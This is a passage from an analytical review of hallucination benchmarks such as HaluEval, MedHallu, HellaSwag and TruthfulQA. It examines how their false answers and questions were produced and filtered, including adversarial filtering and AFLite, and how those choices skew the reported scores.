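| Question answering: factualness | 1,378 | 245 |
| Question answering: specificity | 5,102 | 278 |
| Question answering: inference | 1,240 | 1,027 |
| Dialogue: extrinsic-soft | 8,330 | 465 |
| Dialogue: extrinsic-hard | 1,196 | 344 |
| Dialogue: extrinsic-grouped | 474 | 82 |
| Summaries: factual | 2,614 | 3,106 |
| Summaries: non-factual | 3,562 | 705 |
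| Summaries: intrinsic | 3,824 | 57 |

They stress that the first pattern in each task accounts for more than half of the failures, and conclude that models lack the relevant knowledge or can't connect it to the text. But the count for factual summaries is impossible, and the question-answering figures have a milder version of the same problem. If ChatGPT judged only about half of the false answers, those included about 1,140 comprehension errors and 620 inference errors, fewer than it supposedly missed. A separate run on all 10,000 false answers would explain the question-answering figures but not the summary count, so at least some of the pattern labels must be wrong.

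### Does similarity to the truth explain the difficulty?

Li and colleagues attribute the low scores to the false texts' similarity to the true ones, and they see the contrast condition as support for this explanation. When ChatGPT was given the true answer for comparison, it did no better than chance in question answering, and it did equally badly with summaries.

Position bias could produce the same result. If ChatGPT had to pick the true text from a randomly ordered pair and mostly chose by position, it would score about 50% however different the texts were. Li and colleagues don't describe how they laid out the pairs, so either explanation is possible. The dialogue score of 68.67% shows that ChatGPT could sometimes tell the texts apart, but position bias can be weaker on one task than on another.

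The failures by pattern don't fit the similarity explanation well either. If it were right, extrinsic-soft errors, which swap in a very similar name, would be the hardest dialogue errors to catch. But ChatGPT missed 6% of these, compared with 29% of extrinsic-hard errors, in which the substitute is dissimilar. Extrinsic-soft errors account for the most failures only because they make up 83% of the false replies. The mislabelled patterns could affect this comparison too.

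Missing knowledge explains more of the errors than similarity does. A model that doesn't know Kentucky's roads has to guess, however carefully it reasons. Giving ChatGPT retrieved facts raised its question-answering score by 14 points. Step-by-step reasoning lowered that score by three points but raised the score for summaries, where the evidence was in the prompt. Reasoning seems to have helped only when ChatGPT had evidence to reason from. Similarity may still matter, because a false answer that looks like the true one forces the model to rely on facts it may not have.

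If the answers were very similar, however, no detector should be able to tell them apart without knowing the facts. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a small classifier called DeBERTa on 21,000 HaluEval items from all three tasks. It was right on 96.7% of new question-answering items. Removing the source passages from the test items lowered its F1 score only from 0.97 to 0.96 on question answering, but from 0.96 to 0.73 on summaries.

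Chundru and Biswas think the false answers contain implausible names or inconsistent numbers, which the classifier can detect from the question and answer alone. That may be true of some, but a small classifier is unlikely to encode thousands of obscure facts like the one about Zilpo Road. The difference in length that *Chainpoll* reports is a simpler explanation. Either way, the true and false answers differ in ways that a model can be trained to detect without the evidence. ChatGPT, without that training, apparently couldn't use those differences. The similarity explanation may therefore apply to single items, such as the one about the two highways, but not to the question-answering set as a whole.

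ChatGPT may also have been right in some cases where the label was wrong. Vague answers like "author" are the most likely examples. Yet ChatGPT missed very few answers of the specificity type, only 278 out of 5,102. The answers it caught weren't necessarily false, though, because the test prompt lists excessive generality as a kind of hallucination, so ChatGPT could flag a vague answer while accepting that it was true.

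### How later models do

The 2023 scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *From Detection to Diagnosis*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 10,000 HaluEval question-answering items, with the passage supplied. GPT-4.1 judged 82.98% of them correctly and o4-mini 83.26%. The most comparable figure from 2023 is ChatGPT's 76.83% with retrieved knowledge, although the prompts and evidence differed. Even Qwen3-4B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, reached about 75%.

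An improvement of about six points is small between such different generations of models, particularly when they were given the evidence. In the same study, o4-mini scored 94 on another test, CovidQA, and 83 on HaluEval, using a version of F1 that averages over the true and false classes. Both OpenAI models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so their scores don't establish an upper limit. But if the remaining items were simply hard, more reasoning should help, and the evidence on that is mixed. When Liu and colleagues turned on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode, its HaluEval accuracy fell from 81.26% to 77.66%, while its F1 rose on all six other datasets they used. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained less than a point on HaluEval.

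ChatGPT's question-answering score also fell when it reasoned step by step in 2023, but unlike Qwen3-32B, it wasn't given the passage. So missing knowledge can't easily explain the newer result. The extra reasoning may have led Qwen3-32B to disagree with some labels that were wrong or debatable, or to overthink simple cases. Someone would have to read the disputed items to find out which.

Researchers also use HaluEval in ways that rely less on its false answers. *CHORD* (2026) gives models the dataset's questions and passages, has them write their own answers, and tests whether a detector can find the errors. It does not show the models the false answer that ChatGPT selected in 2023, and uses that answer only as a reference for recognising similar mistakes.

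## Keeping only the answers that fool a detector

HaluEval's judge had to keep one of its two false answers even when neither was convincing. A stricter filter runs each candidate answer through a detector and keeps only those the detector classifies as true. Researchers call this adversarial filtering, and they call the detector the filter model. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method five years before HaluEval, to build a multiple-choice test of common sense.

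### One round, step by step

Each question starts with a gold answer, a few false answers that are in the dataset for now, and a large reserve of other false answers. A program then repeats four steps:

1. Split the questions at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a filter model on the training part to tell gold answers from false ones.
3. Have the filter model score every answer in the test part. A false answer is easy if it scores below the gold answer.
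4. Replace some of the easy answers with answers from the reserve that score higher.

Suppose there are ten questions, each with three false answers in the dataset and 17 in reserve. The program trains a filter model on eight of the questions, and the Zilpo Road question is one of the other two. With invented scores, the round might go like this:

| Answer in the dataset | Score | Result of the round |
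|---|---|---|
| U.S. Highway 60 (gold) | 0.70 | stays |
| Interstate 64 | 0.74 | stays |
| U.S. Highway 23 | 0.55 | replaced by U.S. Highway 70 (0.72) |
| Lake Michigan | 0.05 | replaced by U.S. Highway 68 (0.61) |

The round reduced the number of false answers that the filter model rates below the gold answer from two of the three to one. U.S. Highway 68 is still easy because a new answer only has to score higher than the one it replaces. A later round may remove it.

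The program trains a new filter model in every round because replacing answers changes the clues that distinguish false ones. If false answers often name something that isn't a road, the filter model will learn that clue, and the program will remove answers like "Lake Michigan". The next filter model must then rely on another clue, such as length or an odd turn of phrase, and the program removes the answers that contain it. The rounds end when the filter model's accuracy stops falling.

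Zellers and colleagues define the goal mathematically. Leave one item out of a dataset $D$ of $N$ items, train a model $f$ on the rest, and measure its error $L$ on the missing item. The average over all items is

$$I(D, f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_{\theta_i}, (x_i, y_i)\big),$$

where $x_i$ is the item, $y_i$ its label, and $\theta_i$ what the model learned without it. A dataset is adversarial for $f$ if this average is high, meaning that training on most of the dataset doesn't help with the remainder. Nobody can directly compute the set of false answers that maximises $I$, so the program raises it round by round.

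A designer can also prompt a chatbot to act as the detector, which removes the need for splitting and training. The generator writes a replacement for each candidate the chatbot rejects. But because the chatbot never learns from the dataset's labels, it probably won't pick up on patterns that a trained filter model will, such as false answers tending to be longer than true ones.

### SWAG and the arrival of BERT

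A SWAG question has a video caption, the start of the next caption, and four possible endings. In one question, a woman on a stage sits down at a piano. The right ending is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and one wrong ending is that she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

The right ending usually came from the real caption. An LSTM, a type of language model common before today's chatbots, wrote 1,023 candidate wrong endings for each context. Adversarial filtering cut these to nine, replacing two easy endings per context in each round and using 80% of the data for training.

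The filter combined four small models. One used the lengths of the texts and how predictable their wording was, another used averaged numerical representations of the words, a third used short runs of words, and the fourth used the sequence of common words and parts of speech. Zellers and colleagues chose models that could detect style but contained little information about the physical world, since style shouldn't reveal what happens next in a video. The filter's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. For the first 100 rounds, the researchers used only the model based on length and predictability, but the answers that fooled it did not fool the other three.

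Crowd workers then saw the real ending alongside five filtered ones. They ranked the real ending first or second 73.7% of the time, and rated a third of the machine-written endings as likely. Zellers and colleagues dropped wrong endings that a worker ranked best or called gibberish. The finished dataset had 113,000 questions and cost $23,000, about 20 cents per question.

The filter did remove simple clues. The program fastText, which relies on words and short phrases, scored only 29% on SWAG, where guessing gives 25%. It had scored 67% on SNLI, an older dataset where guessing gives about 34%. In SNLI, people wrote the sentences to be judged, and the task is to decide whether each one follows from another sentence. The best model on SWAG reached 59.2%, while five people voting together reached 88%.

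Then Google released BERT, a much stronger language model, which scored 86.7%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why it did so well. When they removed the context and trained BERT on the endings alone, it still chose the right ending 74.8% of the time. When they kept the context but scrambled the words of every ending, its score fell by less than ten points. So BERT had mostly learned to distinguish human writing from the LSTM's, and needed little knowledge of the events described.

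A stronger filter would not have made SWAG hard for BERT, because the LSTM wrote too few endings that could pass for human ones. Zellers and colleagues tested this by repeating the filtering with BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, as the filter model. Its accuracy on the LSTM's endings settled at about 75% however long the filtering went on, but on endings written by OpenAI's first GPT model, it dropped below 30%.

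### HellaSwag

For HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues used GPT as the generator and BERT-Large as the filter. They also added how-to articles from WikiHow as a second source.

| | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | LSTM | GPT |
| Filter | four small style models | BERT-Large |
| Wrong endings per context after filtering | 9 | 9 for captions, 5 for WikiHow |
| Filter's accuracy before and after | about 60%, then near chance | 70–90%, then about 40% (WikiHow) |
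| Best model on the finished test | 59.2% | 47.3% |
| People on the finished test | 88% | 95.6% |

Filtering worked better on shorter endings. It lowered BERT's accuracy on WikiHow to about 35% with one-sentence endings, to 40% with two sentences, and to 50% with three, since longer text has more places for mistakes that reveal that a machine wrote it. But people need enough text to notice that an ending is nonsense. Zellers and colleagues chose two sentences, and people then answered 93.5% of the WikiHow questions correctly before any human review.

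The video captions had endings about a third as long, and after filtering, people got only 60% right while BERT got 25.5%. Many of the "wrong" endings were plausible, so crowd workers replaced the ones that seemed realistic, and the researchers kept the contexts on which workers agreed most. In the finished test, people's accuracy rose to 94% and BERT's to about 52%. Much of the captions' difficulty after filtering had come from endings that weren't clearly wrong, and hallucination test sets filtered without human review could have the same problem.

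HellaSwag was also hard for models that had played no part in the filtering. The model that scored 59.2% on SWAG scored 33.3% on HellaSwag. This result is weak evidence about stronger models, so Zellers and colleagues simulated one by filtering with BERT-Base and testing BERT-Large, which has three times as many parameters. BERT-Large scored 63% on the WikiHow questions, which people hadn't reviewed in this experiment.

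The HellaSwag paper estimated that, without better algorithms or hardware, a model would need over 100,000 years of training on a single graphics processor to match people on its test. Six years later, Qwen2.5 32B, an open model of moderate size, scored 92%.

### The case against HellaSwag

That score comes from *What the HellaSwag?*, in which Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) argue that HellaSwag doesn't measure common sense and that nobody should use it in its present form. They tested ten models with and without the text that comes before the endings, and on average 68% of the models' choices stayed the same.

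Some of that agreement is harmless, since a model that can guess an ending from its wording may also understand the context. Chizhov and colleagues' figures add up to about 70% accuracy for Qwen2.5 32B on HellaSwag without the context, which is a more serious problem. BERT scored 74.8% on SWAG without the context, so HellaSwag by then had nearly the same fault.

Memorisation might explain part of this, because the questions and answers have been public since 2019. Chizhov and colleagues think it isn't the main cause, since models repeat their wrong choices as well as their right ones. Their argument works well for the small models, which typically repeated a wrong choice on about a quarter or more of the questions. Qwen2.5 32B did so on only 3%, so memorisation could still explain its score.

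They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet inspect all 10,042 questions in the public validation set. It found another ending as good as the official one in 21.1% of the questions and no plausible ending in 4.1%. In its first inspection, which covered grammar and sense, only 4.9% of the questions had no faults. The 21.1% figure is probably too high. If a fifth of the questions had two equally good endings and people chose between them at random, they would get about 10% of all questions wrong, but in the original study the majority vote of five people was wrong on only 4.4%.

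Claude also judged 39.7% of the contexts ungrammatical, including nearly all of those from video captions. The contexts came from the captions and GPT wrote only the wrong endings, so neither GPT nor the filtering caused this fault, although Chizhov and colleagues blame GPT. In 84.5% of the questions, at least one wrong ending was nonsense even without the context. Zellers and colleagues had wanted endings that people would find ridiculous but BERT would fail to reject. A later model that can recognise nonsense can reject these endings without using the context.

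Chizhov and colleagues then made a cleaned version, GoldenSwag. They removed 4,064 questions with faulty contexts, 1,975 more with grammatical errors in the wrong endings, and 583 more with several good endings. They also removed questions whose endings differed too much in length, after finding that the small model Llama 3.2 1B scored 72% when the right ending was the longest and 59% when a wrong ending was. Finally, they removed 1,076 questions that at least seven of their ten models had answered correctly without the context. This left 1,525 questions, 98.2% of them from WikiHow.

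On GoldenSwag, the larger models scored higher than on HellaSwag and the smaller ones lower. Without the context, the smaller models did worse than chance. That is partly because the same models were used to choose which questions to remove, so it doesn't prove that the shortcut is gone. Testing other models without the context would show how much of the shortcut remains.

### AFLite

The final step in making GoldenSwag was a crude form of adversarial filtering that removed questions models could answer without the context and did not replace them. AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) does this more systematically. It works on any labelled dataset and needs no generator. An earlier team devised it for Winogrande, another test of common sense, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) analysed it in detail.

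They first train a language model on a small share of the data, which they then set aside, and use that model to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers. This happens only once. The program then splits the items at random many times. For each split, it trains a simple linear classifier on one part and has it predict the labels in the other. An item's predictability score is the share of those predictions that are correct:

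$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{\text{correct predictions for item } i}{\text{all predictions for item } i}.$$

In each round, the program removes the highest-scoring items that reach a threshold $\tau$, up to a fixed number. It then recalculates the remaining items' scores, and stops when too few reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its minimum size.

*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) describes a simple version, with 20 classifiers and a threshold of 0.8. For example, an item in the prediction part of ten splits is removed if the classifiers label it correctly nine times, a score of 0.9, but stays if they do so only seven times.

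The average of the scores estimates how accurately such classifiers can label items they haven't seen. Ideally, a designer would find the subset of at least $n$ items that makes this accuracy as low as possible. There are too many subsets to try, so AFLite removes the highest-scoring items first, which may bring the accuracy close to that minimum.

AFLite relies on the only partly correct assumption that a linear classifier is too simple to label an item reliably unless the item contains an artefact. The classifier's inputs are numbers from a strong language model, which may already capture some of the meaning. An item can also be predictable because it is easy, and Le Bras and colleagues accept that AFLite may remove such items.

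Their results on SNLI show both effects. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 92.6% on the original dataset and 62.6% after filtering. Filtering had cut the training data from 550,000 items to 92,000, but training on 92,000 randomly chosen items lowered the score only to 88.3%. A version of RoBERTa that saw only one of the two sentences fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, so filtering had removed many of the shortcuts. But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, which suggests that the remaining items were harder or more ambiguous for people too.

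Stronger filters made the data harder, as they had for HellaSwag. RoBERTa scored 78.9% on data filtered with an older model's numbers, 71.4% with BERT's, and 62.6% with its own. BERT also scored lower on data filtered with RoBERTa's numbers (57.0%) than on data filtered with its own (61.8%). The filtering lowered both models' scores here, but RoBERTa stayed ahead of BERT on every version.

AFLite could in principle clean up a finished hallucination test, but it might remove most of the items in some tests. Chundru and Biswas's classifier labelled nearly all of HaluEval's question-answering items correctly. If simpler classifiers did nearly as well, AFLite would leave little of that set, and generating new false answers would make more sense.

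### How MedHallu filters its answers

MedHallu applies detector-based filtering to hallucinations, using prompted chatbots as the detectors instead of trained classifiers. Pandit and colleagues took 10,000 questions from PubMedQA, a collection based on the abstracts of medical papers. Experts had annotated 1,000 of them, and the other 9,000 came from PubMedQA's machine-labelled part.

The generator, Qwen2.5-14B, receives the question, the correct answer, the relevant part of the abstract, and definitions and examples of four types of error. It writes a false answer and a justification, and is encouraged to use invented studies and expert opinions in the justification. The standard test prompt includes the answer but not the justification. Pandit and colleagues also keep each false answer's length within 10% of the correct answer's, a tighter limit than HaluEval's.

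Three filter models then judge the answer: GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each sees the question with the true and false answers, but not the abstract, and picks the more accurate answer. A model that picks the false one has been fooled. The answer's grade is hard if it fools all three, medium if it fools two and easy if it fools one. (The paper also describes a rule that a majority must be fooled, but under that rule no answer could earn the grade "easy" in this way.)

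Requiring a false answer to fool only one of three models is a weak filter. If all three chose at random, 87.5% of false answers would pass, and of those, 14% would be hard, 43% medium and 43% easy. The actual grades are about equally common, with hard slightly ahead. The same answers therefore fooled multiple models more often than chance would predict, which suggests that the hard answers have something misleading in common.

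An answer must also pass a correctness check. A classifier trained to recognise when one statement follows from another estimates how strongly the false answer $H$ implies the true answer $G$, and the reverse. The smaller of the two values must stay below a threshold:

$$\min\big(\text{NLI}(H \to G),\ \text{NLI}(G \to H)\big) < 0.75.$$

Llama 3.1 also compares the meanings of the two answers. Both steps catch paraphrases of the correct answer, but neither shows that the new answer is false. "Penicillin kills bacteria" follows from a full explanation of how penicillin treats strep throat, but the explanation doesn't follow from that sentence. The smaller of the two entailment scores is therefore low, so the true sentence passes as a hallucination.

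If an answer fails either test, Pandit and colleagues revise it with TextGrad, a method for improving text through written criticism. GPT-4o mini describes what gave the answer away, and the generator tries again. The process stops as soon as an answer passes both tests, without searching for a harder one.

After about five failures, the program takes the candidate whose meaning is closest to the correct answer and adds it to the dataset with the grade "easy". This is the weakest part of the design, because some candidates fail by saying the same thing as the correct answer, and choosing the closest match favours those candidates. Dropping the question would have been safer. Pandit and colleagues don't report how many answers entered the dataset this way.

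### MedHallu's scores by grade

The table gives F1 scores for six of the 14 models that Pandit and colleagues tested. The first four columns are for tests without the abstract and the last two for tests with it.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall | Hard, with abstract | Overall, with abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.844 | 0.758 | 0.625 | 0.737 | 0.811 | 0.877 |
| GPT-4o mini (filter) | 0.783 | 0.603 | 0.446 | 0.607 | 0.761 | 0.841 |
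| Gemma 2 9B (filter) | 0.693 | 0.512 | 0.347 | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (filter) | 0.733 | 0.528 | 0.402 | 0.553 | 0.770 | 0.839 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (generator) | 0.773 | 0.611 | 0.483 | 0.619 | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.679 | 0.515 | 0.372 | 0.522 | 0.722 | 0.797 |

The grades also reflect difficulty for models other than the three filter models. Without the abstract, the filter models' scores fall by 0.33 to 0.35 from easy to hard, which is expected because their own mistakes defined the grades. But the score of Llama 3.1 8B, which had no part in setting the grades, falls by 0.31, and that of the stronger GPT-4o falls by 0.22.

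On a test with equal numbers of true and false answers, a program that always replied "hallucinated" would get an F1 of 0.667. Without the abstract, GPT-4o was the only one of the 14 models to beat that score. When it could also reply "not sure", it gave a definite answer on only about a third of the questions.

With the abstract, all six models did far better, and GPT-4o's gap between easy and hard questions shrank from 0.22 to 0.14. The filter models had not been given the abstract, so they selected answers that are hard to reject from memory. One hard question is whether the vision loss in amblyopia, or lazy eye, is permanent. According to the abstract, older patients who lose sight in their good eye can regain some vision in the weak one. The false answer says the loss is permanent unless treated in childhood. This is close to what doctors traditionally taught, so a model that learned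 the traditional view could easily prefer it without the abstract.

Detection rates also varied by type of error. Qwen2.5-7B, used as the detector, caught 76.6% of the answers with fabricated evidence but only 54% of those with incomplete information. Pandit and colleagues conclude that partly accurate claims are harder to detect than outright inventions. They may be right, but incomplete answers are also the most likely to be true, and if they are true, not flagging them was correct.

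### Are harder answers closer to the truth?

In a further experiment, Pandit and colleagues generated 50 candidates for each question, kept them all, and grouped those that implied each other. Answers in the same group usually either all fooled the detectors or all failed to. For example, one question was whether a certain type of small liver tumour counts as early cancer, and the correct answer is that it doesn't. Candidates that called it early because of its small size fooled the detectors, while those that cited its "high histological grade" did not.

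A large pool therefore helps a filter only if it contains many different ideas, and rewording one that has failed is unlikely to help.

The groups that fooled detectors were closer to the correct answer by all three measures that Pandit and colleagues used. Their average cosine similarity, which compares meaning on a scale up to 1, was 0.715, against 0.696 for the other groups. On a measure of shared words, they scored 0.358 against 0.319. These differences are too consistent to be chance, but they are small, and closeness to the correct answer is by itself a poor predictor of whether an answer will fool a detector. Some of the closest answers may also fool detectors because they are partly correct.

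### One filter, a panel or repeated rounds

A single prompted filter model needs the fewest calls, one per candidate. It keeps answers that fall in that model's knowledge gaps, so a test model with different gaps may easily detect many of them.

A panel of three models needs three calls per candidate, and more if rejected answers go back for rewriting. MedHallu's generator ran for about 26 hours on four graphics processors, which is modest for 10,000 items. The share of candidates that pass depends on how many models they must fool. Suppose each model is fooled by 30% of the candidates, independently of the others. A single model would keep 30%, while a panel would keep 66% if candidates had to fool at least one model and 3% if they had to fool all three. MedHallu requires only one, so its panel is a looser filter than any of its members would be alone, and is mainly useful for grading the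 answers by difficulty. Answers that fool all three models are less likely to depend on one model's quirks, but they are more likely to reflect a widespread belief or a wrong label.

Repeated rounds with trained filter models take the most computation. SWAG needed about 94 million generated endings for its 92,000 contexts, and HellaSwag retrained BERT-Large in every round. AFLite takes much less computation because the language model processes each item only once and the classifiers are tiny, but it discards items. Repeated training can remove clues that run through a whole dataset, which a prompted chatbot judging one answer at a time can easily miss. Le Bras and colleagues measured the benefit of repetition on SNLI. RoBERTa scored 72.1% after they used one model to remove the most predictable items in a single pass, compared with 62.6% on a dataset of the same size produced by the full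 procedure.

A sensible compromise for hallucination tests would be to use a prompted panel to find misleading answers, then train a classifier on the finished set using only the answers. If the classifier can tell true answers from false ones well above chance, the false answers still contain traces of how they were made, and the designer can replace the ones it identifies most reliably. Each round takes one small training run, and the designer can stop when the classifier's accuracy is close to chance.

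## Choosing questions on which models already go wrong

HaluEval's judge and MedHallu's panel choose among false answers that a chatbot wrote on request. A test designer can instead select questions that models tend to get wrong and have a model answer them normally. Because the model isn't asked for a false answer, its errors are semi-natural and carry no traces of such a request.

### HaluEval's general set

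Li and colleagues used this method for HaluEval's general set, the 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses that people labelled. From 52,000 instructions in Alpaca's training data, they selected those for which ChatGPT's three responses to the same instruction agreed least. They measured agreement with BERTScore, which matches each word in one text with the word closest in meaning in the other.

Three labellers checked each response for unverifiable, false or irrelevant content, marked the passages containing it, and settled disagreements by majority vote. Their agreement was high, at 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one example, a user asks for the oldest photo of a cat, and ChatGPT names "Cat with Blue Ribbon", which it says Antoine Claudet took in 1840. The labellers marked that claim as a hallucination.

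### Why disagreement hints at error

A model that has learned a fact gives most of the probability to one answer, so it usually repeats that answer when asked again. If it hasn't learned the fact, it spreads the probability over many plausible answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. If a model gives its most likely answer with probability $p$, the probability that three responses all contain that answer is $p^3$, which is 86% when $p$ is 0.95 but only 13% when $p$ is 0.5.

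In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI models the same factual questions 100 times each. The more often a model gave its most common answer to a question, the more likely that answer was to be correct. For o1-preview, the frequency of the answer roughly matched its chance of being correct, so an answer it gave 70 times out of 100 had about a 70% chance of being right.

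Unlike those questions, many of Alpaca's instructions don't have a single short correct answer. One asks for five important dates in US history. ChatGPT could write three accurate lists with different dates, and their low similarity wouldn't indicate an error. In the response that Li and colleagues discuss, ChatGPT dated the signing of the Declaration of Independence to 4 July 1776. They count this as a mistake because most of the signing took place on 2 August. But so many people believe the 4 July date that ChatGPT would probably give it every time, so comparing its responses wouldn't reveal the mistake.

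The method's main weakness is that it tends to miss mistakes a model makes consistently. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) describe one kind, imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that a model assigns a high probability because they appear so often in its training text. When they asked GPT-3 how long a goldfish's memory is, it answered three seconds, even when they reworded the question. A filter that keeps only the least consistent responses would tend to drop that question. Belikova and Rykov accordingly call consistency an indirect proxy for factual support. BERTScore probably misses some inconsistent errors too, since two long responses that differ only in a date are still very similar overall.

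### What the 19.5% figure measures

The labellers found hallucinations in 977 of the 5,000 responses, or 19.5%. Li and colleagues present this as the share of ChatGPT's responses that contain hallucinations, but it applies only to the instructions they selected. If $r$ is the hallucination rate for the 47,000 instructions they discarded, the rate for the whole collection is

$$\frac{977 + 47{,}000\,r}{52{,}000}.$$

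If none of the responses to the discarded instructions contained hallucinations, the overall rate is 1.9%. If 5% did, it is 6.4%, and if 10% did, it is 10.9%. The overall rate is 19.5% only if the filter made no difference. Nobody labelled the discarded responses, so we can't tell which of these is closest.

Labelling an extra 500 randomly chosen responses from the discarded group would have been enough to estimate $r$ to within about two percentage points, if $r$ were near 5%. It would also have shown whether low similarity picks out hallucinations, which Li and colleagues assumed based on earlier work.

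### A program that never finds a hallucination

Li and colleagues also used the general set as a detection test, asking models whether each response contained a hallucination. A program that always replied "no hallucination" would be right 80.46% of the time, because that share of the responses contain none. None of the 11 models in their main comparison, eight of which are in the table, was more accurate.

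| Detector | Accuracy on the general set (%) |
|---|---|
| Always "no hallucination" | 80.46 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-002) | 80.42 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-003) | 80.40 |
| ChatGPT | 79.44 |
| Claude 2 | 75.00 |
| GPT-3 | 72.72 |
| Llama 2 | 20.46 |
| Always "hallucination" | 19.54 |
| Vicuna | 19.48 |
| Falcon | 18.98 |

The two InstructGPT models, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 to follow instructions, scored within three responses of a program that never flags anything. We can't tell from their accuracy whether they flagged almost nothing or caught many hallucinations and wrongly flagged about as many sound responses. Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon probably flagged nearly everything.

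The imbalance also makes the general set look easier than the rest of HaluEval. ChatGPT scored 79.44% on the general set, a point less than it would have scored by always giving the same answer. It scored 62.59% on question answering, but that set is about half true and half false, so this was more than 12 points better than always giving the same answer.

A useless detector can even have higher accuracy than a useful one. A detector that caught all 977 hallucinations but also flagged a quarter of the sound responses would score 79.9%, less than the program that catches none. Averaging the share of hallucinations caught and the share of sound responses passed avoids this problem. The useful detector then scores 87.5%, and any detector that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

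It is unclear whether ChatGPT failed to beat the constant reply, because Li and colleagues list its accuracy on the general set as 86.22% in a second table, rising to 90.73% with retrieved knowledge. The two tables match on the other three tasks, and the paper doesn't explain why they differ on this one.

Lin and colleagues handled the same problem better when they trained a version of GPT-3, called GPT-judge, to label models' answers as true or false. It agreed with human labels on 96.2% of the answers from the largest GPT-3 model. They also reported that calling every answer false would score 79.6%, which shows how much GPT-judge adds. The comparison still slightly favors GPT-judge, because its training data included reference answers to the same questions.

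### Filtering questions to measure error rates

TruthfulQA itself is a test of how often models give false answers, as are SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues built, and the test that Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024), in *HaluEval-Wild*, made from real users' requests. In all of them, the model under test normally writes its own answers, and a person or another model grades them. The designers filtered the questions with different models and by different rules:

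| Test | Filter model | A question stays if | Questions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, general set | ChatGPT | its three responses are among the least alike | all 5,000 |
| HaluEval-Wild | Alpaca, after a classifier | Alpaca hallucinates | all 500 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-3 175B | GPT-3 isn't consistently right | 437 of 817 |
| SimpleQA | four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4 | at least one of the four is wrong | all 4,326 |

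### HaluEval-Wild

Zhu and colleagues started with about 100,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT from the ShareGPT collection. They noticed that difficult requests often drew replies with phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" or "As an AI language model". They gathered 4,270 requests that drew such replies and an equal number that did not, and trained a version of Llama 2 to tell them apart. This classifier was right on 81.4% of validation examples, and it picked out 8,067 requests from the whole collection.

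GPT-4 sorted the requests into five types: requests for information the model can't have, complex reasoning problems, requests for inappropriate content, requests involving images or sound, and confused or mistaken questions. After people checked the types, Zhu and colleagues gave the requests to Alpaca and dropped any that didn't make it hallucinate. They continued until they had 100 of each type.

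The classifier detects apologies, which are a poor sign of error. A chatbot that apologises because it can't produce a photo has behaved correctly, and HaluEval-Wild's grading rule doesn't count an admission of inability as a hallucination. The test therefore partly measures whether a model declines requests it can't fulfil. On requests involving images, sound or video, Alpaca hallucinated 99% of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 41% and GPT-4 Turbo 9%.

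Across all five types, hallucination rates ranged from 18.64% for GPT-4 Turbo to 99.20% for Alpaca, whose rate is so high mostly because the requests were selected for its failures. GPT-3.5 Turbo hallucinated on 35.47% of the requests and the largest Llama 2 chat model on 60.36%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that these rates don't represent everyday use. Users don't make the five types of request equally often, and the final 500 requests leave out most of what they ask. Belikova and Rykov warn more generally that such tests contain too many of the failures they were designed to provoke.

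The grading adds some uncertainty. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers using web searches, then judged the models' responses against them. Three experts examined 20 of the reference answers and found hallucinations in one (5%). If that rate held for the whole set, about 25 reference answers would be faulty, enough to matter for a model that errs on fewer than 100 requests. The published rates are also for models from early 2024 or before, so they are a poor guide to current ones.

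### TruthfulQA's filtered and unfiltered questions

Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. They had the largest GPT-3 model answer each question several times, with some randomness, and dropped the questions it consistently got right. This left 437 questions. They then wrote another 380 without trying them on GPT-3.

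Unlike the filter for HaluEval's general set, this rule keeps questions to which a model gives the same false answer every time. It can do so because the researchers already knew the right answers. Li and colleagues could apply their filter to 52,000 instructions because comparing responses for similarity doesn't require knowing the right answers.

Unusually, TruthfulQA also reports scores for the unfiltered questions alone. Each score below is the average truth rating, from 0 to 1, that human judges gave the answers. The last column is calculated from the other two.

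| Model | All 817 questions | 380 unfiltered | 437 filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 350M | 0.330 | 0.378 | 0.288 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 0.236 | 0.258 | 0.217 |
| GPT-3 175B (filter model) | 0.209 | 0.284 | 0.144 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.261 | 0.287 | 0.238 |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 0.386 | 0.375 | 0.396 |

The largest GPT-3 model scored about half as well on the filtered questions as on the others, a much bigger gap than for models not used for filtering. This affects the paper's best-known finding, that larger models were generally less truthful. On all 817 questions, GPT-3's score fell with every increase in size. On the unfiltered questions, it rose slightly between the 6.7B and 175B models, a difference small enough to be chance. So the last drop in GPT-3's score seems to come from the filter. The broader finding still holds, because in the family that includes GPT-J, which Lin and colleagues didn't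 use for filtering, the score on unfiltered questions fell from 0.384 for the smallest model to 0.287 for the largest.

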